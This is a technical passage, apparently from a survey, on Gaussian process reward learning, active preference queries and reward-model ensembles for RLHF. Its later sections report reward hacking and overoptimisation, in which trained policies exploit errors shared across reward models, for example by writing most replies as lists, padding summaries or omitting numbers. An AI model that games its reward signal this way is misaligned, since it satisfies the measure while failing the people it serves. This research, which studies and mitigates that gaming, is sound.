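Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian prior by a likelihood factor for each answer, and the product is not Gaussian. Suppose the answers are noise-free and the prior gives a and b the same mean reward. The answer that a beats b then rules out every reward function under which b is better, so the distribution of r(a) − r(b) becomes a bell curve with its left half missing. If the answers are noisy, those reward functions become less likely rather than impossible, but the distribution is still lopsided.

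The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian in its place in two steps.

1. Find the most probable rewards for the compared options by minimising −Σ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r. Here K is the kernel matrix, and zₖ is the winner's reward minus the loser's in comparison k, divided by √2 σ. The function is convex, so a standard search finds its minimum. These rewards serve as the posterior mean.
2. Calculate the matrix W of second derivatives of the first term at that point. The approximate posterior covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹.

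Take the kernel of the running example, a noise variance of 0.25, and a single answer that x = 0 beats x = 2.

| Distribution | Mean of r(0) − r(2) | Standard deviation | Probability that x = 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0 | 1.32 | 50% |
| Exact posterior | 0.92 | 0.94 | 16% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.71 | 0.87 | 21% |

The Laplace mean is too low because the method centers its Gaussian on the distribution's peak, which lies below the mean when the distribution is lopsided in this direction. Expectation propagation, a slower method that fits a Gaussian factor to each answer in turn, would give the exact mean and standard deviation in this one-answer case. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) checked both methods against long sampling runs on yes-or-no data in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* and found expectation propagation more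 accurate.

With ratings, the posterior variance depends only on where the data lie, but with comparisons it also depends on the answers, because W does. An answer to which the model assigns a probability near 1, with z = 3, adds about a fiftieth as much to W as one with z = 0, and a surprising answer, with z = −3, adds more than either. Lindner and colleagues treat each answer of 1 or −1 as a noisy measurement of the reward difference, which removes this dependence. Their formulas stay simple, but they have to scale all rewards to between 0 and 1 so that (1 + r(a) − r(b))/2 is a valid probability.

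### A dialogue system that asks when it is unsure

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone system that gives information about restaurants in Cambridge. A successful call earns 20 points, and each turn subtracts one. The system cannot observe whether callers got what they wanted, and asking all of them is a nuisance.

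1. A neural network condenses the dialogue into 64 numbers. The researchers trained it beforehand on 8,565 dialogues, without any success labels.
2. A Gaussian process with a probit likelihood, fitted by expectation propagation, gives the probability of success as Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)), where μ and s² are the posterior mean and variance for that dialogue.
3. If the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks whether the caller found all the information and adds the answer to its data. Otherwise it relies on the prediction.
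4. The policy learns from the resulting reward.

For the first 50 calls the band was wider, so that the system asked more often.

The rule does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If μ = 2 and the variance is zero, the probability of success is 98 per cent and the system does not ask. If the variance is 4, the probability falls to 81 per cent and the system asks. But when μ = 0, the probability is 50 per cent however small the variance, so the system would keep asking about dialogues on which callers disagree.

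Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each, made by paid crowd workers. The system asked for feedback after 454 of the 2,550 calls, or 18 per cent. Between calls 400 and 500, callers rated 91.7 per cent of dialogues successful, against 90.7 per cent for a system that asked after every call and learned directly from the answers, a gap that could be due to chance. From call 500 to call 850 the figures were 90.9 and 87.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues attribute it to the Gaussian process's noise model, since workers often rated calls carelessly and the other system treated every rating as correct.

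The predictions for the other 2,096 calls were less reliable at identifying failures. Callers considered 204 of these calls failures, but the model classified only 52 per cent of them as such, so the policy received the full success reward for about 98 failed calls. These made up 5 per cent of the calls that the model classified as successes, well within the 15 per cent that the threshold allows. They are dangerous because the model's confidence in them was high. If the policy drifted towards such calls, the system would not ask callers about them and so would not detect the failures.

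### Comparisons that carry the most information

Robots raise the same problem with trajectories in place of calls. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. They model the reward as a Gaussian process over a few features of the trajectory, such as speed and distance to the nearest car, and use the Laplace approximation after each answer. The next question is the pair that maximises the expected information, in bits, that the answer gives about the reward function:

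H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

H is the entropy, which is one bit when two answers are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The first term is large when the model cannot predict the answer. The second is small when a person with a definite reward function would answer consistently, so the criterion also favours questions that people find easy.

In the running example, before any data is collected, the model gives each option in a comparison a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. With a noise variance of 0.25, comparing x = 0 with x = 2 yields 0.51 bits of information on average. Comparing x = 0 with x = 0.5 yields only 0.16 bits, because the kernel makes the two rewards similar and noise mostly determines the answer. Comparing x = 0 with itself yields no information. The dialogue system's rule could not distinguish these three questions.

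Comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, so Bıyık and colleagues fix it with a kernel that sets the reward of one reference trajectory to zero. This still allows any set of preferences, but it narrows the prior on reward differences that involve the reference. In the running example, if x = 0 is the reference, the prior standard deviation of r(0) − r(2) falls from 1.32 to 0.99.

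In simulated driving and throwing tasks, chosen questions taught the model faster than random ones. The Gaussian process did better than a linear reward model when the simulated person's reward was quadratic. The linear model learned faster when the reward was linear, but the Gaussian process caught up. The advantage of chosen questions depends partly on the test set. Bıyık and colleagues used a deliberately varied set because most randomly generated trajectories are dull, with the car creeping back and forth. They note that random questions could look as good or better on an unfiltered set.

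Ten people then taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned different scores to eight targets, and the robot used 15 comparisons per method to learn a reward over the speed and angle of its shot.

| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
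| Linear | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward is highest at an extreme speed and an extreme angle, so the third robot could not have learned to aim for a target in the middle, however many answers it received. The accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person, but the ratings of the final shots agree with them. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar limit in a simulated human–robot system. With chosen questions, a Gaussian process kept improving, while a linear model stopped improving when it still got more than 10 per cent of preferences wrong. Noisier answers increased both the number of questions needed and the relative advantage of choosing the questions.

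### Questions that decide between policies

An answer can provide information about the reward function without changing what the agent should do. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has four moves to collect food in a small maze. The robot doesn't know how much its user likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for ratings. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four. But because of the walls, only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and leave the pear, and they differ over the apple and the corn, so asking about those two is enough.

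Their algorithm, Information Directed Reward Learning, finds such questions as follows.

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. These are the candidates, since each is the best policy for some plausible reward function.
2. For every pair of candidates, calculate the variance of the difference between their returns. Select the pair with the largest variance.
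3. For every available question, calculate what that variance would be after the answer. Ask the question that leaves the least.
4. Update the posterior with the answer, refresh the candidates from time to time, and return to step 2.
5. When the questions run out, train the final policy on the posterior mean.

A Gaussian process makes step 3 exact. Let Δ = d − d′ be the difference between the two occupancy vectors, and suppose a question asks for a weighted sum of rewards c·r, with noise variance σₙ². The variance of the difference in return after the answer is

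ΔᵀΣΔ − (ΔᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σₙ²)

The remaining variance does not depend on the answer, so the algorithm can compare all questions in advance. In the maze, Δ is 1 for the apple, −1 for the corn and 0 for the rest. If the four rewards are independent with variance 1 and the ratings have no noise, the variance starts at 2. Rating the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2. Rating the apple reduces it to 1, and rating the corn as well reduces it to 0, so the robot doesn't need to know anything about the pear.

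Step 2 ranks pairs by the variance of their difference and ignores the mean. It picks a pair whose difference has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 over one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, although it is unclear which option is better only in the second pair. Step 1 limits this problem because a policy that is almost certainly worse rarely becomes a candidate.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers. In one set of tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings of short clips.

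| Choice of questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Largest variance of the answer | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Asking the questions with the most uncertain answers worked no better than asking at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. The new method first asked about positions near the start, then about positions farther along as the policy reached them. It produced better policies, even though its reward model was not always more accurate overall. It took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the simpler rules, mainly because it trained extra policies.

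The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator, the method only slightly outperformed choosing questions by how much they would reveal about the reward. With 1,400 comparisons, a version using a neural network reward model learned faster on average across a set of standard movement tasks, but did worse than random questions on a few of them. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model trained this way may not transfer to a new environment. If someone moved a wall in the maze and brought the pear within reach, the robot would have to start asking questions again. Regan and Boutilier also focus on the policy when asking about reward bounds, but they use regret instead of variance.

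### Spreading one reward over many steps

Sometimes the only feedback is a total at the end of an episode. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, use a Gaussian process to divide such a total R among the steps, so that the agent has a reward to learn from at each one. A neural network supplies the mean function m(s, a). Each step's target is whatever the predictions for the other steps leave unexplained:

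yᵢ = R − Σ m(sₜ, aₜ), summed over all steps t other than i

They then adjust the network, the kernel and the noise variance to minimise

½ (y − m)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − m) + ½ log det(K + σₙ²I)

The first term measures the misfit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit anything. If K is the identity matrix and there is no noise, the objective reduces to the squared error of the predicted total, which earlier methods minimise.

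Each episode has only one prediction error, and the kernel determines how strongly it affects each step. Xiao and Yu describe the kernel as pooling the prediction errors of related steps, but subtracting m(sᵢ, aᵢ) from the target gives R minus the sum of all the predictions, which is the same for every step. Suppose an episode consists of two nearly identical steps and one unrelated step, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. The error then has a weight of 0.80 on the unrelated step and 0.44 on each of the other two, so repeated behaviour in effect shares roughly the credit of a single step.

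The method was tested in four simulated movement tasks, with the reward withheld until the end of the episode. It outperformed three alternatives: learning from the total directly, dividing the total equally among the steps, and an earlier method that estimates the division from random subsets of steps. The simulator computed the totals, so no human judgement was involved. The squared-exponential kernel was the best of three kernels in three tasks and the worst in the walking task, where Xiao and Yu suspect that the reward changes abruptly. No single initial length-scale suited every task.

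The variance does not affect how cautious the policy is, because the learning algorithm receives only m(s, a) and the method never calculates a posterior variance for any state-action pair. The kernel and the noise affect how m is trained, but the agent then treats m as the true reward. The method could have made fuller use of the Gaussian process, because the total is a sum of rewards. The exact update that Lindner and colleagues derive for weighted sums therefore applies to it, and would also give a covariance for the steps.

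### Questions for language reward models

A full Gaussian process is hard to scale to language models, but the Laplace approximation also works on part of a neural network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train a reward model on comparisons as usual, then apply the approximation to its last layer of about 512 weights. The rest of the network turns each response into a list of features φ, and the reward is their weighted sum. Gaussian uncertainty about the weights makes the reward a Gaussian process. The covariance between the rewards of two responses with features φ and φ′ is φᵀH⁻¹φ′, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

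To choose a comparison, the method draws one set of weights from this distribution and takes the response with the highest reward under those weights. It then picks the rival that scores highest on a weighted mixture of its chance of winning and the uncertainty about which response would win. When the mixture weight α is 1, only the chance of winning counts, and when α is 0, only the uncertainty does.

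They tested this on a language model with 70 million parameters, with another reward model standing in for the human judge. After 1,400 comparisons, averaged over three runs, the reward model predicted 59.7 per cent of preferences correctly with α = 0.5, compared with 56.1 per cent for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons and a single run, the best result was 63.5 per cent, with α = 1, which ignores uncertainty when picking the rival. Pure uncertainty-seeking reached 58.7 per cent, and random pairs reached 54.9. Chosen pairs beat random ones at every α they tried. However, the random baseline scored lower with more data than with less, so differences of a point or two between settings mean little.

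*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) models uncertainty in the network's weights beyond the last layer. It records the weights during initial training, finds the few directions in which they varied most, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over weight changes along those directions. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which makes a new linear approximation each time.

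Researchers have not settled how much large language models benefit from careful choice of questions. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the paper's rule picked better responses out of eight than those trained under two competing rules, as judged by two stronger reward models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection by uncertainty and reward margin in online direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found little reason to prefer such selection to random choice. A selection rule has little to add if a strong model's own responses already make informative pairs.

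A language model can also supply the answers in place of people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sends difficult comparisons to a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. On the hard part of one benchmark, such a judge was right 78.9 per cent of the time and a leading reward model 46.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing, but the judge is too slow to assess every pair during training. The paper's reward model ends in an approximate Gaussian process layer, which takes both responses together and returns a reward difference g and an uncertainty factor u that grows with distance from the training data. The method calls the judge when u is high rather than when g is close to zero, because a near-tie may reflect real disagreement that no judge can resolve. For the same number of calls, this gave more accurate preferences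 and better policies after training than calling the judge at random.

For the remaining pairs, the policy learns from g/u, so uncertain comparisons influence it less. Unlike pessimism, this shrinks uncertain advantages and disadvantages equally.

### Seeking uncertainty and avoiding it

An agent has reason to seek out uncertain options while it can still ask people about them, and to avoid them when it can't. In the earlier example, option A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and option B has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. An agent that can't ask, and ranks options by the return it has a 0.9 probability of reaching, prefers A.

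Now suppose the agent can ask one question, which reveals the reward of one option exactly. Asking about A is almost worthless, since A's reward would have to be five standard deviations above its mean to exceed B's mean. If the agent asks about B, it can choose B when the answer is above 1 and A otherwise, which yields an average reward of 1.70, compared with 1.50 for choosing B without asking. Doubling B's standard deviation raises that average to 2.07 but lowers B's score for the agent that cannot ask from 0.22 to −1.06.

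Caution matters again once the questions stop. Bıyık and colleagues' robot plays the shot with the highest estimated reward, and Lindner and colleagues train the final policy on the posterior mean, so both ignore the remaining uncertainty. Ignoring it is reasonable if the answers have settled every choice that matters, but asking 15 or 20 questions does not guarantee that. The covariance used to select the questions could also be used to compute the penalty in a percentile objective for the final policy. Cercola and colleagues leave the use of their uncertainty estimates in policy training to future work.

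In language model training, the policy usually writes the responses that people compare. Applying the uncertainty penalty too early makes the policy avoid responses the reward model is uncertain about. People then seldom judge those responses, so the reward model stays uncertain about them, though some may be better than any the policy has tried. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by training separate candidate policies on sampled reward functions, some of which assign high reward to unfamiliar behaviour, and drawing questions from what those policies do.

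## Reward model ensembles and the choice of uncertainty penalty

Once the questions stop, a designer has to decide how strongly the remaining uncertainty should restrain the policy. In language model training, designers usually estimate that uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models instead of a Gaussian process. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante et al., 2026) calls ensembles the predominant approach. The members of the simplest ensembles differ only in their random seeds, as in the k-of-N experiments, and the variance of their scores estimates epistemic uncertainty. To save computation, many teams use one pretrained language model for all the members and train only a small separate part for each.

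Standard learning algorithms need a single number for each response, so the scores of all the ensemble members must be combined into one effective reward. How they are combined determines how disagreement among the members affects the policy.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_K of K members:

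- the mean, μ = (1/K) Σ Rᵢ
- the minimum, min Rᵢ
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ², where σ² = (1/K) Σ (Rᵢ − μ)²

Suppose four of five members score a response 0 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 10. The mean is 2, so under the mean rule this response beats one that all five members score 1. The minimum rule gives it 0, and the variance rule with λ = 0.1 gives it 2 − 0.1 × 16 = 0.4, so it loses to the other response under both.

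The mean rule applies the average-case objective to an ensemble, so it ignores disagreement among the members. The minimum rule scores each response by the lowest reward any member gives it, whereas k-of-N training uses the models under which the policy as a whole scores worst.

To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on the same labels. These models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

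They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against each rule using best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 8.4 at the largest n they tried, 12,500. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model's weights in small steps.

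With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The mean rule overoptimised when the labels were noisy, while the minimum and variance rules did not overoptimise with either kind of label.

With PPO, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

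Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the members' rewards for the policy's responses during PPO. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule and by about 20 per cent under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved towards responses that some members overrated. Because the variance rule directly penalises variance, the improvement in gold reward is stronger evidence for the rule than the low variance is. Four or five members gave most of the benefit, and a wide range of λ values worked.

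### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of the reward r of one response. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q in order to lower the average reward, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

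r̃ = min over Q of [E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p)]

The minimum has an exact solution.

1. Write C for the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β)/C. This distribution shifts probability from high rewards to low ones.
2. Substitute log p = log Q* + r/β + log C into the KL divergence. The reward terms cancel, and the total in the brackets becomes β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.
3. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore does best with Q = Q*.

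The effective reward is then

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The mean and minimum rules are the limits of the exact formula. As β grows, any change to p is penalized too heavily to benefit the adversary, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks to zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. For K members, r̃ is never more than β log K above the minimum.

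The Gaussian penalty grows with the variance of the scores, while the percentile penalty grows with their standard deviation, σ. Doubling σ therefore quadruples the Gaussian penalty. The Gaussian penalty is smaller than σ when σ is below 2β and larger when σ is above 2β.

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, so there is no extra parameter to tune. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal, since the KL weight limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, while β reflects how much the designer distrusts the reward distribution.

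The experiments of Coste and colleagues do not support setting the adversary's β equal to the KL weight. Their PPO runs used a KL weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the formula λ = 1/(2β) would give λ = 50. A λ of 0.1 instead corresponds to β = 5, which is 500 times the KL weight. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for an ensemble whose variance is miscalibrated. Fixing λ by formula removes that correction, so any error in the variance carries over into the penalty.

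### An ensemble split eight to two

The Gaussian formula can be far from the exact one when the members' scores form two clusters. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with a suspect response that eight of ten members score high and two score low. If the eight scores are 1 and the other two are −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
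| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 10, the formulas agree. At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two dissenters from 20 to 65 per cent, and the exact value is 0.18. The Gaussian formula is not pessimistic enough here because it does not account for the skew in the scores.

The variance doesn't capture the direction in which the scores are skewed. If eight members score a response 0.2 and two score it 2.2, the mean and variance are again 0.6 and 0.64, so the Gaussian formula still gives 0.28, but the exact value is 0.39. The two low-scoring members of the original ensemble may have detected a flaw that the others missed, whereas the two high-scoring members here may be wrongly rewarding a trick, and the majority's low score already limits the damage.

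At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives −2.6, although no member scored the response below −1. Reweighting the ten members cannot produce an average below −1, so the −2.6 comes from the lower tail of a Gaussian that does not describe the ensemble. In this example, the formula gives a value below every member's score whenever β is less than 0.2. KL weights that small are common, so a designer who sets λ to 1/(2β) could easily run into this problem.

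Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles. When β is small, a single low score dominates the exact formula, and a few members give a poor estimate of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent of the true value with five members and Gaussian scores. If the true variance is 1 and λ is 50, the penalty should be 50, but an error of that size raises or lowers it by about 35.

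A reward model with Gaussian uncertainty in its last layer avoids the mismatch because the Gaussian formula is exact for it. The designer still has to trust the variance the model returns.

### The version that rewards uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward with the signs reversed:

r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)]

For a Gaussian reward, this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty adds a bonus. The derivation treats choosing a response as an inference problem. It introduces an imaginary event, "this response is optimal", and assumes that the event has probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r. It shifts the rewards so that the maximum possible reward is zero, which keeps this probability at or below one.

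Averaging over the uncertain reward gives the event a probability of E[exp(r/β)]. With the reference policy π₀ as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives a policy proportional to π₀ E[exp(r/β)]. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π₀ exp(r̃/β), and equating the two gives the formula for r̃.

With β = 1, this formula gives the response that splits the ensemble eight to two an effective reward of 0.81. That response has a mean reward of only 0.6, but it would beat a response whose reward is known to be 0.7.

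This bonus comes from taking the exponential of the reward before averaging, which gives the highest possible rewards most of the weight. Averaging the KL-penalised objective itself instead gives the average-case rule, in which the effective reward is the mean, 0.6. Hahami and colleagues call the exponential rule Bayes-optimal only under the assumed likelihood exp(r/β). They also note that this likelihood has no strict interpretation for Gaussian rewards, which have no maximum to shift to zero.

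This derivation supports adding a bonus only if the designer is willing to assume that likelihood. The penalty also depends on an assumption, that an adversary can distort the reward distribution but is penalized for doing so. From the same ten scores, the three formulas give 0.18, 0.60 and 0.81 at β = 1, so the data do not determine which attitude to take toward uncertainty.

### A separate adversary for every response

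The adversary in the derivation changes each response's reward distribution separately, so the effective reward ignores covariances between responses, as the step-by-step minimum in Lavaland did. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one of which scores responses a and b at 2 and 0, and the other at 0 and 2. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average reward of 1 according to both members.

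With β = 1, the exact formula still lowers the effective reward of each response from 1 to 0.57, and the minimum rule lowers it to 0.

For Gaussian errors, the penalty from separate adversaries is the average reward variance of the policy's responses, divided by 2β. With a single adversary for the whole reward function, the penalty would be the variance of the policy's average reward, also divided by 2β, and it is never larger than the penalty from separate adversaries. For the earlier policy that spreads its probability over 100 responses, the penalty from separate adversaries is 100 times the single-adversary penalty if the errors are independent, and about twice as large if their correlation is 0.5.

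Penalising each response separately for its uncertainty is more practical because it turns the reward distribution into an ordinary reward function, which any existing algorithm can optimise. A penalty on the uncertainty of the policy's average reward requires the covariances between the rewards of different responses. The separate penalty may also suit a user who sees only one response.

Comparing members response by response also requires a common baseline, because each member may add a different constant to its scores for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless without one. If one member's constant is far below the others', its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble reduces to that member. They set the constant by adding a small regularization term to each reward model's training objective,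 proportional to (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² for every compared pair, which pushes the sum of the two scores towards zero.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

A penalty on disagreement helps only if the members disagree where the ensemble is wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) reported a discouraging early test of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started with a different random last layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

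They used the ensemble to select 4,096 human comparisons for training. Selecting those on which its members disagreed most worked no better than selecting at random. To find out why, they replaced the human raters with a reward model that supplied known preference probabilities, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly.

The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The variance therefore explained at most about 13 per cent of the differences in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem lay in its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model.

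Eisenstein and colleagues tested that explanation. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. The largest ones judged 71.4 per cent of summary comparisons correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

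The models differed much more when they had to pick the best of 64 summaries. Pairs of the largest models chose the same summary 43 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26 per cent if they did not. On average, a model gave its own choice a score of 2.88, other models with the same pretraining seed gave it 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore tends to give high scores to summaries that one of its members overrates.

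The next table gives the share of prompts on which the response selected by the largest reward models beat one from the original policy. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
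| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped, but penalising disagreement did not. The plain mean did best on both tasks, whereas Coste and colleagues had found that the mean overoptimised with noisy labels. This may be partly because picking the best of 64 optimises much less strongly than picking the best of 12,500, with a KL divergence of 3.2 instead of 8.4.

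The penalty also brought no consistent benefit in PPO training, where the policies moved much further, so milder optimisation cannot be the whole explanation. On the assistant task, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 while training against ensembles of their smallest reward models. With five pretraining seeds, the judge's average reward fell from 1.75 to 1.22 under the mean rule and from 1.70 to 0.64 with a penalty of one standard deviation. With five fine-tuning seeds, the penalty did slightly better than the mean, but the reward fell by more than 1.3 points under both rules.

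Evaluation after PPO showed more overoptimisation when the judge was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on these comparisons, than when it was the model trained on them. A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can share the ensemble's errors and so overstate its performance.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues identified several forms of overoptimisation that the ensembles did not prevent. After training against the ensemble, policies trained for helpfulness wrote around 50 per cent of their replies as lists. In the human comparisons, about 8 per cent of replies were lists, and the rate was roughly the same for preferred and rejected replies. Summarisation policies trained on human preferences doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the original post. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out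 numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

These behaviors also appeared in policies trained against individual members. The minimum rule protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate a response, but here every member overrated the responses. The variance rule also fails in this case because when members agree on a mistaken score, the variance of their scores is close to zero.

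Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimisation moves the policy into those regions. By contrast, the variance of a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel rises far from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend studying methods that explicitly represent distance from the human comparisons, and cite Gaussian process preference learning as an example.

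Recent comparisons of uncertainty methods have not settled the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested ensembles and other existing methods on three preference datasets and found that keeping only the least uncertain predictions generally improved accuracy, but not consistently across datasets and measures. Yang and colleagues compared several ensemble and Bayesian designs and found that model size and initialization mattered most. They recommend starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

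That advice conflicts with the advice to vary the pretraining. A good shared starting point makes each member more accurate, but any errors in it pass to all of them. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration on preference data, not on responses from a policy trained against the model, so their results do not show which effect is larger after optimisation.

### What more members can remove

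Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that when a policy is trained with a KL penalty on the mean reward of an ensemble, its true reward converges, as the ensemble grows, to that of a policy trained the same way on r̄, the average reward function over all possible training runs. The result assumes that each run independently draws a bounded reward function from the same distribution.

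If the individual errors average out to zero, r̄ is the true reward function, and as the ensemble grows, its performance approaches the best possible with that KL penalty. If every run tends to overrate lists, r̄ overrates them too, and performance instead approaches that of a policy that exploits lists.

The argument has two steps. First, the mean of n independent draws differs from r̄ by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the difference takes four times as many ensemble members. Second, two reward functions lead to policies whose true rewards differ by at most a constant times the difference between the reward functions on the reference policy's responses.

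The constant can be very large. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the KL weight is 0.1, its worst-case bound is exp(20)/0.1, or about 4.9 billion. The theorem therefore gives the limit that a growing ensemble approaches, but not how many members a designer needs.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that members share from the error that makes them disagree. Suppose each of J members has an error c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all members and the uⱼ are independent of c and of one another. Then

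variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) (J − 1)/J

Disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores, does not contain c. For example, two ensembles might each have five members, with each member's error having a total variance of 1.

| Source of error | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely individual | 0.80 | 0.20 |
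| 90% shared | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A variance penalty would be ten times as large for the ensemble with individual errors as for the one with shared errors, although the first ensemble's mean is far more accurate. The penalty covers only the individual errors, which averaging mostly removes, and not the shared ones.

Afrin and Shihab express the loss from correlated errors as an effective number of members. If each pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, then J members reduce the error of the mean only as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. Five members with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.09 independent members, and a hundred members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to slightly less than two.

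The shared error also limits how far a policy can safely search. For best-of-K selection with Gaussian-like errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the ensemble overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from an offset that is constant for each prompt, where v is the variance of the error in the ensemble mean. With K = 64, the bound is 1.3 for the ensemble with individual errors and 2.8 for the one with mostly shared errors.

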